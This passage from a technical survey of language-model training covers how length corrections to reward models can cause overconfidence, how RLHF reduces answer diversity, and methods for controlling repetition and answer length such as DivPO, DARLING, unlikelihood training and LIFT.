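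This experiment shows the harm more clearly than its cause. Stated confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the extra overconfidence comes from the models being wrong more often. Pressure that moved from length to confidence would explain the rise in confidence more directly than the fall in accuracy. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment also penalised a small model whose responses were already short, under a training limit of 256 tokens. An assistant that writes 2,000 tokens can cut more before it loses anything useful.

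### Why a fixed test set misses the damage

Developers usually check on a fixed set of answers that a corrected reward model's scores no longer correlate with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But the policy learns from answers it generates itself, where length may correlate with different qualities than in the fixed set.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can close this gap in general. In their construction, each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, all in standard units, and the original reward is the sum of the three. The corrected reward drops length. In the fixed test set the three are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. Assume that confidence and quality are also unrelated in the reference model's answers, which follow a normal distribution. The KL optimum formula then gives the effect of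 the correction on the trained policy:

$$\text{change in confidence} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \text{change in quality} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

Each ρ is a correlation in the reference model's own answers. The original reward favoured length, and so also favoured features correlated with length. When the reward stops favouring length, the policy loses those features too. The table sets β to 1 and adapts the numbers in the proof so that confidence rises, as in the experiment.

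| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but also more overconfident |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same test set, reward model and correction, and differ only in the reference model. Any score on the test set must therefore be the same in all four, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer.

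An evaluator can partly get around this by using test answers from the reference model and weighting each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable once the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives, which is where reward hacking tends to happen.

### Checks to run after a correction

For a team that has corrected a reward for length, Lamparth and colleagues prescribe the following checks:

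- Use the corrected reward in best-of-n sampling or a short reinforcement learning run from a fixed reference model, and measure the true quality of the resulting answers. The judge should not share the reward's specification.
- Measure qualities that the correction does not target. Length, confidence and sycophancy are the minimum, and formatting and hedging are sensible additions.
- Report how widely the reward scores spread before and after. Halving every score leaves the rankings intact but has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.
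- Repeat the test from at least two reference models of different families.
- If the correction relies on data, fit it on at least two kinds, such as human and AI judgements, and see whether the outcome changes.
- Check the correlation between length and reward within each prompt as well as over all prompts together.
- If quality falls, try a fraction of the correction. If some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has removed something useful.

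Passing these checks rules out substitution only among the qualities the team measured. Even so, none of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had enough evidence to establish success. For twelve of them, the papers reported better answers from the trained policy but not whether the untargeted qualities had changed. None of the papers measured the policy's confidence. Lamparth and colleagues' own training experiment also falls short of this standard because it uses only one reference model.

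### Whether GR³ avoids the problem

GR³ passes the first check better than most methods because Li and colleagues trained policies with it and had judges score their answers. They also trained separate models for mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer. The multiplicative penalty did not make a 7-billion-parameter model worse at mathematics, the task it was trained on. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 52.4% to 60.1% while its responses shrank from 13,213 tokens to 7,923.

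The chat results are less conclusive. Li and colleagues measured judges' scores and token counts, but not factual accuracy, stated confidence or sycophancy. A chat model that had started to give more confident answers and get more trivia wrong might still have scored 92.8, particularly if the judge gave confident answers higher scores. The two papers also used the same reward model, so GR³ was also trained with a reward that scored hedged answers lower. In a later test by Weng and colleagues, GR³ lost part of the quality gain, which is another reason for caution.

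GR³ may do less harm. Its chat penalty is tiny until answers are nearly tied on reward, whereas the subtracted penalty applies in full to every answer. GR³ also kept Qwen3-8B's answers close to their original length, while the subtracted penalty at λ = 8 shortened responses from their original 192 tokens to 170. At λ = 4, responses stayed near their original length and the loss of accuracy was small enough that it could be noise, so preventing growth may be safer than making a model write less than it did before.

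A direct comparison would take few resources. A team could train two copies of the same model, one with each kind of penalty, until their answers had the same average length, then test both on the same 1,000 trivia questions and record their accuracy and confidence. If only the model with the subtracted penalty lost accuracy, the form of the penalty would be the cause. If both did, the more likely cause would be the pressure to be brief, or a reward model that gives lower scores to answers expressing doubt.

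## Keeping answers varied and avoiding repetition

Training that makes answers longer also tends to make them more alike. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model for a short story starting "Without a goodbye". All three stories they print open with "Without a goodbye, Elara vanished" and describe her side of the bed as cold.

Someone who asks once gets a decent story and can't notice the repetition. A labeller who compares two stories can't notice it either, because a preference pair records which story is better, not how many earlier stories began the same way. Repetition hurts people who ask again, people who want a range of ideas, and groups whose members all ask for much the same thing. But users want consistency when a request has one right answer, so two people who ask for the maximum dose of a medicine should get the same number.

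### How much variety training removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early, careful measurement of how RLHF affects the variety of a model's answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, both before and after RLHF. RLHF improved the summaries, even on news articles, which the training had not covered. But the 16 summaries of each post shared many more words and were closer in meaning after RLHF. The researchers found no meaningful difference in variety on general instructions, perhaps because their measures are suited to texts about a sentence long, and RLHF had made the answers longer.

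Supervised fine-tuning reduces variety, as does preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much Tülu 3 70B's continuations of the same poem differed in meaning at each stage of training, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The figure was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning therefore accounted for more than two thirds of the drop.

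Different models also give similar answers to the same request. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each request. They reported 25 of the models they tested in detail. They compared the answers using vectors that represent meaning, with 1 as the highest possible similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

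Those figures are far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated requests, which they offer only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers told ideas apart. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

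Counting the ideas in answers shows how varied they are more clearly than comparing vectors does. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model record what each metaphor for time compared it to. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers they checked from the original study by Jiang and colleagues. That study had described two clusters, the river and a weaver, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the answers checked. The original description was therefore wrong, but the answers still had little variety. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

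Nobody knows how this compares with people, who have also long likened time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues started collecting human answers but dropped them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Why training settles on a few answers

If training only maximises reward, the policy ends up giving nothing but the top-scoring answers, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, worked out how far it does, by taking the formula for the ideal policy and comparing two answers:

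$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often and one scores 0.1 points higher. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it gives it about 10⁴³ times as often. Everyone then sees the same answer because of a difference in score that no reader would notice.

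Equal scores don't restore variety either, because the answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If the reference model compares time to a river in 80% of its answers and to a thief in 20%, and both metaphors get the same score, perfect training leaves the split at 80 to 20.

Actual training can do worse than that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for either answer. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up outputting only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty pushes against but doesn't change.

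*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames the KL penalty instead. The two accounts are easier to reconcile once the penalty is split into its parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]$$

H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. Penalising the KL divergence rewards spread, but it also rewards answers to which the reference model gives high probability. The paper's remedy, Soft Preference Learning, lets developers weight these two parts separately. If spread gets a weight of τ and the other part keeps β, the ideal policy becomes the old one raised to the power β/τ and rescaled. With τ twice β, the river and the thief go from 80 and 20 to 67 and 33. This flattening also makes bad answers more likely, so one that was 100 times less likely than the best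 is now only 10 times less likely.

Labellers' tastes add a further push. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Labellers still tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a base model found its text more predictable, and the effect was far too strong to be chance. If the reward contains a bonus of α log π_ref(y) for predictable text, substituting it into the formula for the ideal policy gives:

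$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent on the reference model's probability is 2. The ratio of river to thief answers rises from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so the river makes up 94% of the answers. Halving β raises that to 98%. A slight preference for familiar answers therefore acts as a tie-breaker among equally good ones, and weak KL penalties magnify its effect.

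It is less certain how much of this preference is a bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and well-organised text may also be more predictable. Under the theory, a larger β should preserve more variety, but in an older experiment by Kirk and colleagues, raising β reduced both variety and quality.

### Getting more variety from a finished model

The oldest remedy is to raise the temperature. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, both those that would start a fresh idea and those that would start a mistake. When Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent characters in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. Raising the temperature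 didn't solve the problem, because quality fell sharply. Min-p, a sampling rule designed to add variety without sacrificing quality, did little to make answers more varied in the models that Jiang and colleagues tested.

Rewording the request has some effect on variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that tells the model it is a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that their labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the average number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The researchers didn't test quality, so some of the new answers may be more obscure rather than better.

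Zhang and colleagues' own remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers at once with a probability for each, as in "Tell 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities". A request for one joke tends to get the most typical joke. A request for a set of jokes with probabilities should instead get the most typical set, which has some range. On their automatic measure, this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one piece at a time. They also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

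| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | **2.39** |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | **3.06** |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | **3.01** |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement comes from asking for a list. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories. They may not help at all on factual lists, according to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026). In its tests, GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers. It covered 92.8% of the valid answers when simply asked for all of them, and 87.2% when the request included probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8% rather than 92.4%.

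Plain lists and verbalized sampling both lowered the quality of poems, but less for large models than for small ones. Having the model reason before writing its list improved both quality and variety for large models.

Verbalized sampling also offers control over how varied the answers are. The prompt can ask for answers whose probabilities are each below some threshold, such as 0.10, and a lower threshold gives more varied answers. The drawback is that when the user wants one story, the product has to generate five and discard four.

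### Training for variety among good answers

Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of answers and a reward model scores them. A setting called ρ determines what fraction of the score range counts as good or bad. If the scores run from 2 to 10 and ρ is 0.25, answers scoring 8 to 10 are good and those scoring 2 to 4 are bad. DivPO marks the rarest good answer as chosen and the most common bad answer as rejected. One simple way to measure rarity is by how low a probability the model assigns to the answer.

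Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real requests and tested it on AlpacaEval, counting the distinct words across 32 answers to each prompt:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Distinct words | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 1,393 | 2,643 |
| DPO | 41.3% | 995 | 1,915 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 42.7% | 1,181 | 1,978 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 41.7% | 1,327 | 1,985 |
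| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 42.3% | 1,455 | 2,138 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 31.3% | 1,910 | 3,878 |

Up to ρ = 0.4, DivPO produces 46% more distinct words than DPO with no loss of quality. Raising ρ to 0.5 increases the number of distinct words further but lowers the win rate by 11 points. Even that increase is doubtful evidence of greater variety, since answers became 81% longer and longer answers naturally contain more distinct words.

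In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li and colleagues introduce DARLING, a reinforcement learning method that multiplies each answer's reward by how much it differs from the other answers to the same prompt. The multiplier is the share of those other answers that a classifier judges to have a different meaning. Suppose two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are unlike any of the rest. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two thirds of its reward, while the unusual jokes keep all of theirs. If a "bug" joke scores 0.9 and an unusual one 0.7, the adjusted rewards are 0.6 and 0.7, so training now favours the unusual joke. As with GR³, an answer that scores zero still gets zero after the multiplication, however original it is.

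DARLING improved both variety and quality on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as it had on an 8-billion-parameter model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the larger model's AlpacaEval win rate from 44.6% to 73.3% but cut its distinct answers per prompt from 2.95 to 2.31. DARLING raised both, to 80.4% and 4.26. When Li and colleagues tried DivPO on the smaller model, it produced 4.34 distinct answers per prompt, about twice as many as after ordinary reinforcement learning but fewer than before training. Some of DivPO's extra words in the table above may therefore not add new ideas.

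Training for variety can also make answers longer. When asked for one shop to try for a leather wallet, with no explanation, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Bellroy twice and Coach once, but each time it added a few lines of reasons that the user had said they didn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same quality reward might also have lengthened the answers, so the example doesn't prove that the diversity reward was responsible. It is still a good reason to measure length and instruction-following whenever training targets variety.

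GX-Chen and colleagues derive a correction from their formula. Every answer y above a quality threshold gets the reward of one good answer z, plus β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). With z as the river metaphor and β at 0.1, the thief metaphor gets an extra 0.14, which makes the two equally likely in the ideal policy. On creative requests, a small Qwen model trained this way gave 4.14 or 4.62 distinct answers per prompt, depending on the form of the KL penalty, compared with 3.96 after GRPO. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the smaller gain could easily be noise. GRPO barely reduced variety in this test, from 4.01 to 3.96, so the loss varies between models and training runs.

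The remedies also differ in who can use them:

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Effect on the frontier | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Anyone with access to the setting | Moves along it | More mistakes |
| Rewording the request | Anyone | Unknown | Quality untested |
| Several answers with probabilities | Anyone | Moves closer to it, at least for large models | Unused answers |
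| DivPO | Developers | Shifts it up to ρ = 0.4, then moves along it | A pool of answers for every training prompt |
| DARLING | Developers | Shifts it | A classifier for meaning, and perhaps longer answers |

### Penalties on repeated words

Variety between answers does nothing for a reader whose single answer makes the same point three times. The usual settings for this are the frequency penalty and the presence penalty, which many model providers offer. Both subtract from a token's logit if the answer already contains that token. With z for the logit, n for the number of times the token has appeared, and f and p for the two penalties:

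$$z' = z - f\,n - p\,[n>0]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared and 0 otherwise. The frequency penalty grows each time the token is used, while the presence penalty stays the same after the first use.

If an answer has already used a token three times and both penalties are 0.5, a logit of 5.0 for that token falls to 5.0 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0. An unused token with a logit of 3.5 is not penalized, so it now ranks higher. If these were the only two candidates, the first token's probability would fall from 82% to 38%.

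This works well if the tokens are "delightful" and "charming". But if the model is writing a Python function that adds up prices in a variable called `total`, and the rival token is `sum`, the last line becomes `return sum`. Because `sum` is a built-in Python function, the line runs without an error but returns that function instead of the total price.

Repetition penalties can also affect names and technical terms. After using "the tenant" three times in a contract, a model may switch to "the occupier", which a lawyer could read as a different person. In a textbook, it may replace "reward model" with "scoring network", and students will wonder what the difference is. Many surnames consist of several tokens, so a penalty on one of them can cause the model to misspell the name.

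The correct token often scores high enough to be chosen despite a small penalty. But the frequency penalty grows each time a token is repeated. At a setting of 0.5 with no presence penalty, a comma or closing bracket that has appeared 40 times loses 20 points from its score, which divides its odds by almost 500 million. Long answers and long programs are therefore the most at risk.

The penalties miss much of the repetition that annoys readers. A conclusion that restates the introduction in new words repeats few tokens apart from common ones. Many implementations also count only the tokens in the current answer, so an assistant can end ten answers in a row with the same offer of further help. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that rules about tokens are unreliable even for plain loops, where a model keeps writing the same sentence. It attributes the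 loops to the model's internal state getting stuck in a small region, and proposes acting on that state directly.

### Training against repetition

Training can teach a model which repetitions are wrong. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019, when language models still looped readily. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Their method also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared:

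$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) - a\sum_{c\,\in\,C_t}\log\big(1-p(c)\big)$$

Here x_t is the correct next token, C_t is the set of earlier tokens in the passage, leaving out x_t, and a sets the strength of the second term. If the model gives a wrong repeat a probability of 0.9, the term for that token is 2.3, and at a probability of 0.1 it is only 0.1. The second term doesn't penalize the correct next token when that token is a repeat, as in the last line of the Python function. This is the advantage over the decoding penalties, which apply to needed and unneeded repeats alike.

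A second version of the method has the model write continuations, then lowers the probability of tokens in any phrase it repeats. Both versions reduced looping, and people preferred the resulting text to text from some popular decoding methods. The models were tiny by present standards and only continued passages of text, so the results are weak evidence about chat.

Current assistants repeat themselves differently, by overusing certain words, names and phrases. *Antislop* (Paech et al., 2025) compares a model's writing with human writing to find these patterns, some of which are more than 1,000 times as common in the model's text. This is partly a lack of variety between answers, since the same phrase can appear once in every story.

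*Antislop* offers two remedies, one of which is a sampler that lets the model write until it completes a phrase on a blocklist, then returns to the start of the phrase and has it generate a different continuation. Because the sampler blocks whole phrases, the model can still use the individual words elsewhere. The sampler could suppress more than 8,000 patterns without harming quality, whereas banning tokens made the output unusable at 2,000.

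The other remedy finds where an unwanted phrase began in a text and trains the model to prefer other tokens at that point. This removed about 90% of the unwanted patterns, while scores on mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing held steady or improved. DPO removed fewer patterns, made the writing worse and narrowed its vocabulary. A preference between whole answers applies to everything in them, which training on single tokens at least avoids.

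### How to build a repetition control

Neither method lets a user choose how much repetition to have, and people want different amounts. Someone listening to a lesson may want the main point again at the end, while someone skimming an email does not. Recent work has explored controls for variety between answers. *PRISM* (2026) reports that existing methods rarely let anyone steer diversity on demand and adds a sampling interface that does. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) conditions reinforcement learning on a stated mode. The following design for controlling repetition within an answer is a proposal, and researchers have tested several of its parts separately but not the whole.

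The developer first needs a way to measure repetition. The simplest measure is the share of word sequences that repeat an earlier one. "Nine minutes gives a firm yolk: boil nine minutes" has eight two-word sequences, and one of them, "nine minutes", is a repeat, so it scores 1/8, or 12.5%. "Boil it for nine minutes for a firm yolk" scores zero. For full answers, four-word sequences work better because they leave out most of the repetition that comes from ordinary grammar. Longer texts repeat more by chance, so the developer should measure within stretches of fixed length, such as 200 words. Code, quotations, names and defined terms should not count.

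Counting repeated word sequences misses points that are repeated in different words. To catch these, a language model could split the answer into claims, as factuality checkers do, and mark each one that restates an earlier one. The developer would need to check those marks against people's, because a useful summary can look much like a needless restatement. For conversations, both measures should also compare each answer with the assistant's earlier ones.

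To build the training examples, the developer samples several answers to each prompt and pairs answers that are similar in length and quality but differ in repetition. Suppose two answers of about 200 words score 7.8 and 7.9 for quality, and 2% and 9% for repetition. The first is the chosen answer if the system prompt says "Repetition: low", and the second if it says "Repetition: high". Developers already relabel pairs this way to match a requested length. When one answer is clearly better, it should be chosen at both levels, or the model will learn to put following the setting ahead of being right. Some prompts should state no level, so that the model's default behavior doesn't change.

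Matching for length matters because the easiest way to repeat less is to write less. A model could also lower its repetition score by swapping in synonyms, which would bring back the problem with the contract, or by leaving out a warning that deserves a second mention. A reward that subtracts a repetition score would encourage the same shortcuts, and the developer would have to decide how much weight to give the penalty relative to the other rewards.

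Tests at every level should therefore include requests where repetition is necessary:

| Requests | What to check at each level |
|---|---|
| Explanations and advice | Accuracy, missing points, length and readers' ratings |
| Code | Share of programs that pass their tests |
| Contracts and manuals | One term for each thing throughout |
| Songs, speeches and lessons | Refrains and summaries that the user asked for |
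| Ten-turn conversations | Overlap between each answer and earlier ones |

Measured repetition should rise as the setting goes from low to high, while the share of working programs stays flat. The developer should also run the untrained model on the same requests, once with "Don't repeat yourself" in the prompt and once with a frequency penalty strong enough to give the same repetition score. If the plain instruction does as well on every row, it is the better control because it needs no training.

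## Training a length control that users can set

The simplest length control is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Answer in at most 150 words". A trained control has to work better than that, and how hard this is depends on what kind of length users can request.

### Choosing what the control promises

| Form | Example | Promise | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count | Exactly 100 words | This length and no other | The count is off, even by one |
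| Upper limit | At most 100 words | The answer will fit | An overrun, or a 20-word answer that omits half of what the user needed |
| Named levels | Low, medium, high | Each level gives a longer answer than the one below | Two levels give nearly the same length, or the order reverses |
| Continuous value | A slider from 0 to 1 | A small move makes a small change | Part of the slider does nothing, then the length jumps |

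Exact word counts are much harder for models to hit than ranges. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on both. The models succeeded 47% of the time on average when asked for exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and 89% of the time when asked for between 8 and 12. Most misses were small, averaging about 1.4 words across the eleven models in the main exact-count test, which matters for a button label but not for an explanation.

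An upper limit suits most conversation because the model can stop when it has finished. But a word counter detects only answers that exceed the limit, so someone has to read the answers to find the ones that say too little. Testing named levels requires comparing answers to the same request at each level. GPT‑5's low and medium answers about the blue sky, for instance, differed more in layout than in length. A continuous value offers the finest control, but users can't know what 0.6 means until they try it.

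The developer also has to decide what counts as a word. Zhan and colleagues split text at spaces, so "I'd" is one word, but the counter in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* splits it into two. This difference hardly matters for a limit of 300 words, but it can determine whether a response meets an exact count of 10.

### Teaching a model to obey an upper limit

Length-Instruction Fine-Tuning (LIFT), which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in that paper, turns ordinary preference pairs into lessons about limits. It has five steps:

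1. Discard pairs in which the two answers differ by fewer than 10 words. This margin is called T.
2. Make two copies of each remaining pair, and put a maximum word count at the start of each copy's prompt.
3. In one copy, set a loose limit, 10 words above the longer answer's length. Both answers fit, so the labeller's choice stands.
4. In the other copy, draw a tight limit at random between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer fits, so it becomes the chosen one.
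5. Train with DPO on the new pairs together with the originals, so that the model also keeps practising on prompts with no limit.

Suppose one answer has 180 words and the other 90. The loose limit is 190, and the tight one might be 120.

| Labeller preferred | Limit in the prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 180-word answer | None | 180 words | 90 words |
| | 190 | 180 words | 90 words |
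| | 120 | **90 words** | **180 words** |
| The 90-word answer | None | 90 words | 180 words |
| | 190 | 90 words | 180 words |
| | 120 | 90 words | 180 words |

The order reverses only when the labeller preferred the longer answer and the limit is tight. Those reversals do most of the teaching. With limits of 190 and 120, the model sees the same two answers with opposite labels, and only the number in the prompt differs. Let m be the margin by which the DPO loss favours the long answer. A model that ignores the limit has the same m in both cases, so its combined loss is:

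$$-\log\sigma(m)-\log\sigma(-m)\;\ge\;2\log 2$$

If the model's preference between the answers doesn't depend on the number, the loss is lowest at m = 0, where the model has no preference. The loss can go lower only if the preference depends on the number.

Yuan and colleagues started from 3,200 pairs of human-written answers and discarded 223. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 of the rest and shorter in 1,083, so doubling them gave 5,954 new pairs. By the rules above, 1,894 of these should be reversals. (The paper gives 1,083, apparently the wrong one of the two counts.)

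A weakness of this method is that a tight limit reverses which answer in the pair is preferred, whatever the shorter one contains. If the 180-word answer warns that two medicines interact and the 90-word answer doesn't, the model learns to drop the warning when the limit is 120 words. A developer could reduce this risk by generating a third answer of about 115 words that keeps the warning, and marking it as better than the 90-word one. Pairs in which the short answer is wrong should not go into the training set with a tight limit.

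The same relabelling could train named levels, like those in the proposed repetition control. The 180-word answer would be marked as chosen after "Length: high", and the 90-word answer after "Length: low".

### What LIFT achieved

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues added a length limit to each of 802 prompts from AlpacaEval. They set the limit to the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers to that prompt, and compared the tested model's answer with that shortest one. The tested model lost automatically if its answer exceeded the limit. Otherwise, an AI judge compared the two answers without seeing the limit.

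The leading models of early 2024 often broke the length limits. The April version of GPT-4 Turbo broke 49.3% of them and Claude 3 Opus broke 37.0%, although Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke only 10.2%. The next table compares four older open models before preference training, after ordinary DPO on the original pairs, and after LIFT.

| Starting model | Overruns: before | DPO | LIFT | Win rate: before | DPO | LIFT |
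|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B base | 62.6% | 65.8% | **7.1%** | 0.6% | 4.6% | **13.6%** |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 28.2% | 15.1% | **2.7%** | 11.3% | 10.4% | **14.2%** |
| Llama-3-8B base | 71.6% | 58.1% | **6.1%** | 0.2% | 5.0% | **11.1%** |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.0% | 7.1% | **3.1%** | 22.5% | 25.1% | **25.6%** |

The win rates look like a gain in quality, but most of it comes from the rule that overruns lose. Among answers that fitted the limit, the Llama-2-70B base model won 13.5% after DPO and 14.6% after LIFT. For the Llama-3-8B base model the figures are 11.9% and 11.8%. So LIFT taught these models to fit the space, with little sign that it taught them to use the space better. (The comparison is rough, because the two versions of a model met the limit on different prompts.)

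LIFT also worked on limits tighter than most of those in its training data. Yuan and colleagues cut every limit to a tenth of its original value, which put nearly all of them under 50 words. The Llama-2-70B base model exceeded the limit less than 10% of the time after LIFT, but almost always after ordinary DPO.

When the prompt contained no length limit, results were mostly stable. Compared with DPO, length-controlled win rates rose slightly for three of the four models but fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for Llama-2-70B-Chat. On a separate benchmark of 80 questions, the Llama-2-70B base model's score for mathematics, coding and reasoning fell from 5.30 to 4.77 out of 10, while its score on the other subjects rose from 8.74 to 9.21. The benchmark has too few questions to show whether the drop in mathematics, coding and reasoning is real.

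### How newer models follow a stated length

Later tests cover more kinds of target. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, gave 26 models 360 requests in English and Chinese, each at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. They phrased every length as an exact target, an upper limit and a minimum. For exact targets, d is the difference between the actual and requested length, divided by the requested length, and the score is:

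$$\text{score} = \begin{cases}100\,e^{5d} & \text{if the answer is too short}\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if it is too long}\end{cases}$$

An answer 20% too short scores 37 and one 20% too long scores 67, because a reader can delete extra text but can't add what is missing. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4, and 23 of the 26 models scored below 60.

Upper limits seemed far easier, with 19 models scoring above 90, partly because a model that writes too little when asked for 4,096 words will also satisfy "at most 4,096 words". ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 99.9 on upper limits and 48.7 on exact targets.

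Accuracy fell sharply at long target lengths, and no model consistently scored above 40 at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, more than 10% of answers on average ended early, were refusals or otherwise avoided the task. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) also reports that most models fell short of long targets, though many stayed reasonably accurate up to about 10,000 tokens.

One reason is that models are bad at counting their own words. When Zhang and colleagues had them append a word count to each answer, the counts were often wrong, and GLM-4-9B-Chat tended to repeat the requested number regardless of its answer's actual length. A product should therefore count words with a program. Reasoning models can draft an answer and count its words before replying, which helps with 16-word answers but not with 8,192-word ones.

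Those models are now more than a year old. In the 2026 test by Zhan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 hit 82.3% of exact targets between 5 and 12 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hit 58.3%, and GPT-5.5 hit 62.7% with its reasoning off. These percentages and the LIFEBench scores measure different things, so comparing them can't show how much models have improved.

Success at hitting an exact length depends heavily on the prompt's wording, which is the more useful finding for a developer. "Answer using exactly N words" worked 54.9% of the time across nine models. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" worked 36.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7%. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", Opus succeeded 83.0% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% to 5.0%. Human annotators nearly always took the wordings they saw to require exactly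 N words. Wording had less effect on the 8-to-12-word range, where success fell from 89.4% to 80.6% with the worst wording.

A product with a length setting should insert one tested sentence into the prompt, and the developer should retest it with every new model. Users will also type limits in their own words, so training data should include many phrasings. LIFT used a single template, which Yuan and colleagues list among its limitations.

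### Putting a verbosity rating in the prompt

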